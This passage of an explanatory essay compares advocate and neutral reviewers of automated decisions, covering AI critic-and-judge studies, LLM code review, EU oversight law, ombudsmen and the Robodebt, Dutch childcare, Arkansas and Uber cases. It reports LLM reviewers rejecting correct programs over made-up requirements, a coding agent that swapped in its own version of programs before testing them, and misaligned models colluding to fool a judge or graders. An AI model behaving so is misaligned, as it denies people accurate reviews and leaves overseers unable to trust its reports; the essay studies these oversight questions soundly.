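The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant, although the Qwen figure fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. In those pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. If the critic had only made judges more suspicious, they would have rejected more right answers too. On code, a second consultant did not close the gap, so the benefit seems to come from independent checking rather than from extra text.

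The critic helped only where it was more accurate than the judge and the judge checked its claims. In the bottom two rows, the critic had no real advantage in accuracy, and the judges tended to summarise its claims instead of testing them. Because both conditions were missing in the same pairings, these five pairings can't show which matters more. Before using a critic, an organisation could test for both by giving the critic and the judge the same sample of cases with known answers, then reading the judge's reasons.

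When these critics made mistakes, they mostly endorsed wrong answers, while Kenton and colleagues' trained critics mostly made the opposite mistake of objecting to right ones. This fits how the two roles are defined, since we would expect a neutral reviewer to miss errors and an advocate to raise false alarms. But the studies used different models and tasks, and only one involved training, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

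Rebuttals made little difference in the three successful pairings. In 94 to 99 per cent of cases, judges who read only the opening critique reached the same verdict as judges who read a full exchange of rebuttals. Rebuttals did help Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, perhaps because the critic in that study had learned to bluff and someone needed to answer it.

### The price of suspicion

Asking a reviewer for more than a verdict can also make it more likely to find fault. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short programs, some correct and some buggy, with a description of what each program should do. One prompt asked only whether the program met the description. A second also asked for an explanation. The fullest prompt asked the model to explain any rejection and fix the code, but none told it to attack.

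With the fullest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 73 per cent of the correct programs on one benchmark, up from 26 per cent. Jin and Chen sorted the reasons all five models gave for such rejections. Nearly half were broad claims of a logic error, often with no example to demonstrate it, and another 14 per cent relied on requirements the models had made up.

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study in November with six newer models and found serious faults in the answer key. On one of the three benchmarks, the code that verified the programs never ran its tests, so every program that loaded passed. Farrag checked the answer key with stronger tests, added Java versions of some programs, and later compared disputed programs with their written requirements. The table gives average error rates for the verdict-only prompt and the fullest prompt.

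| Models and labels | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% → 60.7% | 11.5% → 7.9% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% → 20.3% | 6.8% → 5.6% |
| Farrag's models, audited labels | 10.6% → 16.0% | 1.0% → 0.8% |
| Farrag's models, after checking disputes | 3.7% → 5.9% | 1.0% → 0.8% |

Many of the apparent false alarms were real defects. Farrag found 79 supposedly correct programs that had passed the audit but failed on valid inputs, and the reviewers had often named the defect. The last row may slightly favour the reviewers, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs they had rejected. But when an overseer is judged against an official answer, some of the apparent false alarms are probably errors in that answer.

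Greater suspicion caught very few extra bugs. If 10 of 100 programs are buggy, the rates in the last row imply that the fullest prompt wrongly rejects about two more correct programs and catches 0.02 more buggy ones. That is roughly 100 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught, while the averages from Jin and Chen's models imply about 47. The improvement in detection behind the first figure was small enough to be chance. On these grounds alone, a team would prefer the fuller prompt only if it considered a missed bug many times worse than a false alarm.

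When reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanation identified the planted defect in 99.5 per cent of cases, according to AI judges, and their proposed fix passed the tests in 93 per cent. A separate judge can check a specific fault much more easily than a verdict alone. The fixes also carried a risk, since 17.5 per cent of those proposed for programs labelled correct failed the tests or did not run.

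The share of rejections that are wrong depends on how common errors are. If 10 programs in 100 are buggy, about 35 per cent of those rejected under the fullest prompt are correct. If 30 in 100 are buggy, about 12 per cent are. The fullest prompt may also add fewer false rejections as models improve. On the audited labels, it raised false rejections by 7.8 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but only 1.9 for the stronger Claude Opus 5.5.

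In a smaller test, Farrag let a coding agent run programs while it reviewed them. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 18 per cent of the correct ones. In 168 of the 171 reviews where it issued commands, the agent had already replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. It had apparently judged the code faulty before testing it, which is the kind of early verdict that worried Fuller.

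### Problems without an answer key

These experiments all used mathematics, code or puzzles, where researchers can compare a verdict with a known answer, even if the answer key needs checking. A judge can test an alleged bug by running the program on one input, but has no such test for a claim that a care assessment understates how much help someone needs with meals. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on such questions.

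Even in mathematics, finding a flaw in a solution may not show that the answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to rule on the final answer alone, and bad reasoning can still reach the right answer. After a critic exposes a faulty step, the judge may therefore still have to solve the problem itself. Nicholas Bessey's family had the same difficulty with the wrong answers in his assessment.

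None of these studies tested a model that had learned to scheme, or hide its aims from the people checking it. Kenton and colleagues used the same model as generator and critic, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try their hardest to win. Models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. If a colluding critic kept quiet about a flaw, the judge would see the same thing as if a fair critic had found none.

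## Neutral reviewers in practice: human checkers and ombudsmen

European law requires organisations to have people check many of their AI decisions. It specifies what powers and skills these people need, but it does not generally require them to be neutral between the organisation and the person affected. National ombudsmen come closer to neutrality because they work outside the agencies they investigate and represent neither party. Some other ombudsmen are advocates by law.

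### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes on its own and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or another law allows them. In the first two cases, the person can give her view, contest the decision and obtain "human intervention on the part of the controller". The controller is the organisation responsible for the data, so it is usually the other party to the dispute. Under regulators' guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, but an employee loyal to the organisation can meet those conditions.

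An organisation can't always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person sign off on the result. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, notes that the EU's Court of Justice has linked human intervention to fairness in cases about airline passenger data and credit scores. In the credit case, the court held in 2023 that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

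Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in welfare, hiring and policing. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding an output or stopping the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires the overseer to be independent of the organisation. The Act's original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to those built into regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

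Article 14 also requires developers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. They argue that developers are the wrong party to bear this duty, or at least should not bear it alone, because the bias also depends on how the organisation using the system manages its staff. The duty would also be hard to enforce, since for many decisions nobody can establish the right answer and show that the overseer should have reached it.

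The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, has come closer to asking for neutrality. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the decision, the authority to override it, and "fitting intentions". The last means actively trying to reduce risks while considering the interests of everyone involved, including the affected person. This is roughly a neutral reviewer's duty, but the paper is advice rather than law.

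In May 2026, the EDPS turned this advice into a self-assessment list for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The list includes outside audits, accessible appeals and the power to halt a system without fear of reprisal, but it has no item on whether the reviewer is neutral between the institution and the affected person. Under the checklist, more than one person should independently check each high-stakes decision, and disagreements go to a tie-breaker and, if necessary, to senior management.

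That procedure could leave the institution's managers to decide most of the cases in which a reviewer has found an error. Suppose each of two reviewers independently notices 40 per cent of wrong decisions. Together they notice 64 per cent, but both object to only 16 per cent. They disagree about the other 48 per cent, so three-quarters of the errors they find go to a tie-breaker.

Two other items on the checklist would help more with neutrality. One is to audit a sample of decisions with both positive and negative outcomes, which can reveal overpayments, unlike Nebraska's review of tier cuts. The other is to plant false cases to test whether overseers notice them. If an overseer catches 20 of 50 planted errors and also finds 30 real ones, there were probably about 75 real errors, of which she missed about 45. Appeal statistics can't provide this estimate, but it works only if the planted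 errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, which they probably won't be if the model has learned to fool its graders.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that called for human oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly could not do the oversight the policies expected, and that the promise of oversight made it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools. He wanted agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before relying on it.

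A high rate of agreement with a machine is hard to interpret without knowing how often the machine is wrong, though it is often cited as evidence of deference. The EDPS paper reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. If the tool is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, officers who override it in only 5 would leave at least half its errors uncorrected. If it is wrong in only 2, they could correct both errors, but at least three of their five overrides would replace correct results.

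Experiments can separate the effects of good and bad advice. The EDPS paper describes one in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. In another, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, and wrong recommendations worsened their choices when accompanied by short, easy-to-follow explanations. A written explanation therefore may not prevent deference to the AI, much as a lone AI consultant's argument could make a judge less accurate.

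The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied people whose work resembles that of the overseers in the AI Act. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between applicants for jobs or loans. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier done timed addition and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional chose from 12 pairs of applicants and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well.

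One group of 460 chose without help. Another 477 received recommendations from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The remaining 474 received recommendations from a "fair" model that used neither. The professionals were equally likely to follow either model, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because the professionals overrode its recommendations to suit their own preferences. Germans and Italians tended to favour applicants of their own nationality.

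Blind trust in machines does not explain these results well. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), a Commission account of the study, reports that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". This is compatible with the results, since a model can make the overall pattern of choices more discriminatory by changing a minority of them. But together, the results and this account suggest that training staff to resist the machine might give an organisation more of the staff's own biases instead.

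The study also gives reason to doubt that awareness is enough. The researchers had told participants that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate, and had shown them how it weighed each characteristic. Because the warning was about discrimination rather than automation bias, the study doesn't directly test the wording of Article 14. Still, the warning was more specific than the one an overseer is likely to get.

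The participants were human checkers, but their pay did not encourage neutrality. They earned money for picking applicants who performed well, as an employer or a bank would, and nothing for treating applicants fairly. The fair models were also less accurate at predicting performance, at 84.5 per cent compared with about 91.5 per cent for the generic ones, so a participant who cared only about money had some reason to prefer the discriminatory advice. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. The experiment did not test whether someone with a duty to both sides would have done better.

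*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, mentions child welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. It also describes its writers' own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. As Green argued, an organisation has to measure whether a particular reviewer will catch errors.

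### How a reviewer comes to share the institution's view

Capture, in which a reviewer comes to serve the body she is supposed to check, usually develops over time, whereas deference can affect even her first case. She gets her files from the institution, and perhaps her staff and budget too. She meets its officials every week but may meet each complainant only once. If she often rules against the institution, its officials can answer her next request slowly or give her only what she asks for. A complainant has no comparable way to reward or punish her. Giving the institution the benefit of the doubt makes her work easier, so capture doesn't require bribery.

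There is good evidence that institutions put pressure on their own reviewers. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Staff could override the result, but the EDPS paper reports that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, targets for the number of debt notices had a similar effect on staff.

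Outsiders can also depend on the institution for access. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used an algorithm that gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS paper, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. An advisory group outside the regulator had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

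These cases are clearer evidence of pressure and dependence than of a change in what reviewers believe. A reviewer may also come to agree with an institution because she learns how its work is done and which complaints are usually mistaken. An organisation could investigate this by assigning cases at random and comparing new reviewers with experienced ones. If experienced reviewers reverse fewer decisions and miss more planted errors, capture becomes a more likely explanation. If they reverse fewer but catch just as many planted errors, they may simply have become better at dismissing false alarms.

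One remedy is to limit how long a reviewer serves. The EDPS paper includes this among six proposals from Johann Laux, who wants oversight bodies designed on the assumption that their members may be biased or incompetent. Rotation gives a reviewer less time to grow close to an institution, but it also removes her just as she begins to understand the formula. The Nebraska parents needed detailed knowledge to find typing errors in a scoring table, and a short-term reviewer might never acquire it.

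Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a different remedy in *Tripartism: Regulatory Capture and Empowerment* (1991). They were writing about regulators and companies, which both do better if the company fixes problems voluntarily and the regulator doesn't punish every fault. But this cooperation depends on repeated contact and discretion, which also make capture easier. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted to add a public-interest group as a third party. It would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in the negotiations, and be able to bring a case if the regulator failed to.

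Applied to AI decisions, this would let a disability organisation see the scoring rules and the reviewer's evidence, join discussions about fixing the tool, and go to court if the reviewer ignored an error. The reviewer would keep her job and her neutrality, but someone with different interests could check her work and would know if she did the institution a favour.

The group may be captured too, particularly if it depends on the same government for grants. It may also be so hostile to the institution that it blocks reasonable settlements and raises many false alarms. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised both dangers and answered that other groups should be able to compete for the role. Their answer is more convincing for a large industry with many critics than for a small programme like Nebraska's, where there may be no second group with the expertise to compete.

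The three rights don't carry the same risks, however. A hostile group that can only see the scoring rules can't block a settlement, and the reviewer can check any mistake the group claims to find. If the group can also negotiate and sue, its judgement matters much more. Institutions could start by granting access to information, which gives much of the protection against capture with less risk of obstruction.

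### Three kinds of ombudsman

The American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, distinguishes three kinds of ombudsman in its *Standards for the Establishment and Operation of Ombuds Offices* (2004). A **classical ombudsman** is a public official who investigates complaints about government bodies impartially and can publish the findings. An **organisational ombudsman** works within a body such as a university or company and helps people resolve problems there, usually informally. An **advocate ombudsman** acts for a group of people specified in the office's founding law or charter.

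Even an advocate ombudsman is supposed to assess a complaint objectively and press for a remedy only when the facts support it. An ombudsman who follows this standard should therefore raise fewer false alarms than a lawyer, who may present the best case for a client even when she expects to lose.

The United States has advocate ombudsmen for taxpayers and people in long-term care. The National Taxpayer Advocate leads an office inside the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Federal law requires the office to help taxpayers resolve problems with the IRS. The Older Americans Act requires each state to have a long-term care ombudsman, who investigates complaints made by or for residents and represents their interests before government bodies. The table compares these offices with Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, a classical ombudsman who investigates federal agencies.

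| | Commonwealth Ombudsman | National Taxpayer Advocate | Long-term care ombudsmen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts for | Neither side | Taxpayers | Residents |
| Access to evidence | Can compel agencies to provide documents and answers | Works inside the tax agency and uses its records | Can enter care homes, but generally needs consent to see a resident's records |
| Power over the outcome | Recommends, and can report to Parliament | Can order the agency to act or stop in cases of significant hardship | Negotiates, and can seek legal and other remedies |

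All three can take up a problem without waiting for a complaint. This matters for automated decisions because a wrong rule can affect thousands of people who don't know it exists. An ombudsman who investigates the rule can help all of them at once.

The Taxpayer Advocate can give orders and the impartial ombudsman can't, but the Advocate's orders are limited. The head of the IRS or his deputy can cancel one by explaining why in writing, so an order can halt IRS action without finally deciding the case. An impartial ombudsman whose orders were final would both investigate and decide cases, and so would need procedures much like a court's.

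The Taxpayer Advocate works inside the IRS, which gives her access to records but makes capture by the agency easier. US law tries to prevent this by barring her from working elsewhere in the IRS for two years before her appointment and five years after. Her reports also go to Congress without IRS leaders editing them first. The Commonwealth Ombudsman works outside the agencies he reviews, so he has less need of such rules, but he depends more on agencies choosing to follow his advice.

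Agencies often accept that advice but are slower to act on it. The Commonwealth and ACT Ombudsman's *Did They Do What They Said They Would?* (2022) covers investigation reports published over two years from July 2019. Agencies accepted 73 of 77 recommendations but had implemented only 32. Some of the others may have been in progress, but an accepted recommendation doesn't help a person waiting for a payment until the agency implements it.

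Recommendations can still expose serious errors. In August 2025 the same office reported on automated cancellations of unemployment benefits and found that those made under one section of social security law had been unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework*. Someone reviewing one file at a time could easily miss the kind of fault described in the report's subtitle, *When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) states that the agencies accepted the recommendations.

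### An aged-care tool that assessors could not override

The Ombudsman's next major case about automation concerned older Australians who need help at home. An assessor enters a person's information into the Integrated Assessment Tool, and fixed rules determine the person's funding level and priority for home support. Assessors could once change the result. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, the government decided before its 2024–25 budget to remove this power, and the change took effect on 1 November 2025. At a Senate inquiry, Senator David Pocock asked what assessors were for if they could not override the tool.

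Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* notes that the tool combines 11 separate assessments, each with its own error rate. If each were wrong 5 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, about 43 per cent of people would have at least one error in their file. Many of those errors would not change the funding level, but an assessor who noticed one that did could no longer correct the result herself.

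Early figures on reviews suggest that something was going wrong. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while people withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers changed or set aside 59 per cent of the decisions they ruled on, whereas none of the appeals in Nebraska had succeeded. People with bad results are more likely to ask for a review, so the 59 per cent figure can't be applied to all the tool's decisions.

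The Ombudsman's investigation began in April 2026. Some critics thought it too narrow, and HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that it would examine complaints about the tool but not the tool itself. The final report, published on 26 October, went further than that on transparency and law. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives the report's main findings.

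The Ombudsman found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors could not legally replace a result, even if they considered it clinically inappropriate, and the public could not tell how answers led to results. The department had also failed to follow two recommendations from the official inquiry into Robodebt. One was to provide plain-language explanations, a way to seek review and published rules. The other was to set up a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

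The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report came out. The investigation may have prompted the release, although public and political pressure had been building for months. The Ombudsman welcomed it but was unsure whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a result, as Nicholas Bessey's family had needed to do in Nebraska.

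An impartial investigator also helped sort out conflicting accounts of how the department had tested the tool. According to Aged Care Guide, a Senate hearing learned that the algorithm had never been trialled before its introduction. The department told the Ombudsman that it had tried out the questions in 22,000 live assessments in 2023 and used more than 200,000 later assessments to improve the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. An advocate could have made the same point, but the department would have found it easier to dismiss from an opponent.

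The investigation did not test whether the tool's clinical results were right, or estimate how often they were wrong. Without an error rate, nobody can tell whether the old system of human judgement made fewer mistakes, or whether the tool gives people too little support more often than too much. Answering those questions takes clinical expertise, which the Ombudsman's legal powers over documents don't provide. The government has announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

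After an impartial investigation, the Ombudsman recommended a law that would make officials partly advocates. It would let them replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The clinical test is neutral, since a result can be too high or too low for someone's clinical needs, but the best-interests test favours the affected person, who will rarely be harmed by too much support.

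That could be a reasonable choice if misses do much more harm than wrong reversals. But the department argues that funding is limited and that standard rules distribute it more fairly. If the total budget is fixed, a wrong reversal in one person's favour may leave less care for someone who never appealed. The Joint Research Centre's experiment is also a reason for caution, because people who can override a system can act on their own biases. Recording every override, as the EDPS checklist suggests, would at least show who benefits.

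The department only "noted" the main recommendation and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. The Ombudsman could not order the department to do more. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, reports that a Senate committee has since taken up the proposal, calling in November for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool.

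## Who found the errors in four automated decision systems

Nine years before its aged-care report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, but the scheme continued. Legal aid lawyers later challenged it in court, and the government conceded. People tell similar stories about childcare benefits in the Netherlands, home care in Arkansas and drivers whom Uber locked out of its app. In each case, advocates and neutral bodies dealt with the same faulty system, so we can compare who found the fault, when, and what happened next.

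Only the Dutch system clearly included a model that learned from data. Robodebt did simple arithmetic, and Arkansas used a fixed formula. Uber's fraud software applied dozens of rules, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the court case by the law firm BDK Advokati. All four still resemble newer systems in the ways that matter to an overseer, because each applied one method to large numbers of people who could not see how it worked, and staff mostly trusted the results. But none had learned to fool a grader, so they provide less evidence about reward hacking.

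### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a casual worker has the same employer all year. She earns nothing in the 13 fortnights when she claims benefits and $2,000 in each of the other 13. Averaging gives her $1,000 in every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden $13,000. Unless she can disprove this, for example with old payslips, Robodebt treats her as owing the government money.

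The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The court approved A$475 million in new compensation.

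| Date | Who looked | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers advising the social services department | Averaging might not be consistent with the law |
| From 2016 | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Averaging was doubtful or wrong in many individual cases |
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a tribunal member | Robodebt was unlawful |
| April 2017 | Commonwealth Ombudsman | The scheme had flaws, but the report did not call averaging unlawful |
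| February 2019 | Victoria Legal Aid | Averaging was unlawful (first test case) |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer | Parts of the averaging process broke the law |
| November 2019 | Federal Court, with the government's consent | One client's debt was invalid |

A jump in complaints prompted the Ombudsman's investigation, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023), and the government later used the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the report's conclusion more strongly, as a finding that the system complied with legislation.

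The Ombudsman's staff had noticed the legal problem and drafted a passage about it, but the published report left it out. The Royal Commission, the official inquiry that reported in 2023, thought the acting Ombudsman should have included it. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the commission's conclusion that the Ombudsman's investigation "did more harm than good" because it shielded the scheme from its critics.

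Officials also deceived the investigators. According to Royal Commission findings reproduced by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, officials at first kept quiet about the 2014 legal advice, then supplied it with the false explanation that it concerned a different proposal. The Anti-Corruption Commission itself found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, though it cleared four of the six people it investigated. This is the closest any of the four cases comes to overseeing a deceptive model, because the investigators relied on information from people who had something to hide.

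Neutral tribunal members had already found the fault. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister dates the first ruling by one of them, Carney, to 8 March 2017, almost two years before the first test case. The tribunal's first tier was more inquisitorial than adversarial. The department usually sent nobody to argue its side, and the member read the file and questioned the applicant.

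The tribunal did not publish first-tier rulings, however, and each one applied to only one person's debt. The department could have appealed to the second tier, where the argument would have become public, but it did not, and it kept averaging. The minister cites at least 424 cases in which the tribunal objected to averaging, and The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* mentions another 114 in which members accepted it. If both figures come from the same set of rulings, members rejected averaging in about four out of five cases. The Royal Commission found that the 114 rulings had not considered the laws that might make averaging unlawful.

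The manager of the department's appeals branch had not read a key ruling. She told the inquiry that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). But her branch had 400 people, so each would have had to read about 33 decisions a year.

Few people reached the tribunal. Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020) notes that only 1.1 per cent of debts went through a formal internal review, and that many of the reviewing officers used averaging again. Repeating the calculation can reveal a typing error but not a fault in the method.

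Legal Aid also had trouble getting a court to rule on that method. Its first client, Madeleine Masterton, sued in February 2019 over a debt of $3,725.04. Within a week, the benefits agency, Centrelink, cut the debt to $602.87. It then recalculated without averaging and found that she owed nothing, and the government argued that the court had nothing left to decide. Courts similarly don't rule on software evidence when US prosecutors withdraw it.

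Legal Aid responded by filing a second case in June for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken towards a debt of $3,215.38. Averaging had overstated her income almost fourfold for the fortnights in question. When Centrelink obtained her payslips, it decided it had overpaid her by $1.48. It later emerged that, by its own calculations, it had underpaid her by about $480. A lawyer whose only aim was to clear one client's debt would have had no reason to continue after Masterton's was cleared. Legal Aid continued because it wanted a ruling that would help everyone, and Amato had told her lawyers she wanted the same.

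Two weeks before Amato's hearing, Centrelink told staff to stop raising debts based on averages alone. Victoria Legal Aid reports that the government confirmed it had changed the policy after receiving legal advice about the pending cases. This was probably the Solicitor-General's advice of September 2019. If so, a government lawyer wrote the opinion that ended Robodebt, but advocates had given the government a reason to ask for it.

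According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, the inquiry was dismayed that neither the Ombudsman nor the tribunal had hindered the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier rulings. It also asked the government to take account of legal aid lawyers' public-interest work when deciding their funding.

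### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, and parents pay part of the cost themselves. For years, parents who could not prove they had paid their full share had to return the whole benefit. For example, if a year's care cost €10,000 and the benefit covered €9,000, a parent who could prove only €800 of her €1,000 share had to return all €9,000. The authority also stopped payments to whole groups of families when it suspected fraud by a childcare provider. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to choose applications for closer checks, and the model used lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The Dutch government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

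An advocate was the first to challenge the authority. In 2014 the authority stopped payments to a few hundred families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, took on their cases. Many clients with the same problem came to her at once, so she could see that the authority was treating them as a group. An official who reviewed one family's file might have seen only missing paperwork.

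Neutral people then reached similar conclusions. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer inside the tax authority, advised that it had acted wrongly towards these families and should compensate them. In August the National Ombudsman published *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("Fair play, not power play"), a report on 232 of the families. He called their treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended an apology and compensation. But Palmen and the Ombudsman could only advise, and the authority paid no compensation until the end of 2019.

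The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, made the most serious error by a neutral body in this case. It repeatedly upheld the all-or-nothing rule, so parents lost even when they had lawyers. On 23 October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the law allowed the authority to reduce a benefit in proportion to what a parent had failed to pay. Two years later, in a review of its rulings, the court acknowledged that it had kept to the rule for too long. It made this error even though each side argued its case before a judge, as Fuller wanted.

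By the time the court changed course, journalists at RTL Nieuws and Trouw had been publishing details of the affair for over a year, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, had kept demanding documents. In November 2019 an official advisory committee found institutional bias in the Eindhoven case. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the next month. Journalists and members of parliament don't fully fit the role of advocate or neutral reviewer. They had no clients and could report whatever they found, but by this stage they were clearly looking for evidence against the tax authority.

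### Home care in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help at home a disabled person on Medicaid should get. The state then switched about 8,000 people to a formula from interRAI, the research organisation that developed the assessment used to cut Nicholas Bessey's budget. Under the formula, the hours for Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, fell from 56 a week to 32.

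People whose hours had fallen called Legal Aid of Arkansas, and its lawyer Kevin De Liban sued the state in federal court in 2016 and in state court in January 2017. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the litigation exposed two faults. A contractor had installed a version of the formula that ignored problems caused by diabetes. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people wrong results and mostly lowered their hours.

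De Liban could uncover these faults because courts can make officials and contractors answer questions. But the judge stopped the formula in May 2018 because of inadequate public notice, which would have been reason enough even if every calculation had been correct. The state introduced a different assessment the following year.

No auditor or ombudsman seems to have examined the formula before the lawyers did, so this case can't show whether a neutral investigator would have missed the faults. Both faults were of a kind that a programmer could find by comparing the software with its specification.

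### Uber's deactivated drivers

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber's software blocked drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. It suspended drivers temporarily when it suspected fraud or when their customer ratings were too low, and it permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The summary gives no total for the drivers affected. Uber says 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), but that figure covers only one year and excludes drivers blocked for suspected fraud.

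Advocates started both main proceedings. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the French data protection regulator on behalf of 171 drivers. After Uber accused four other drivers of fraud and closed their accounts, they went to court in Amsterdam with support from the App Drivers and Couriers Union.

Uber told the Amsterdam courts that the software only flagged suspected fraud and that employees in its risk team made the final decision. The first court accepted this in March 2021 because two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, as WageIndicator's *March 2021* explains. In April 2023 the appeal court found no evidence that the review of three of the drivers had been "much more than a purely symbolic act", as WageIndicator's *April 2023* words it. The fourth driver had been interviewed before Uber closed the account, and the court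 accepted that a person had played a real part in that decision.

Both courts were neutral, and both heard that Uber employees had the last word. The first was satisfied that the procedure existed, while the second wanted Uber to show what the employees had done. Only Uber could know this, so requiring it to provide the evidence is consistent with Shin's argument that the better-informed side should bear the burden of proof. The second ruling also suggests a simple test of human review, which is whether the organisation can name cases in which the reviewer looked at something other than the machine's output or spoke to the person concerned.

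The appeal court also rejected Uber's argument that explaining its fraud checks would reveal trade secrets, according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers had advised the drivers' lawyer. Six months later, a court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers the explanation they had won and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to the union ADCU's statement *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

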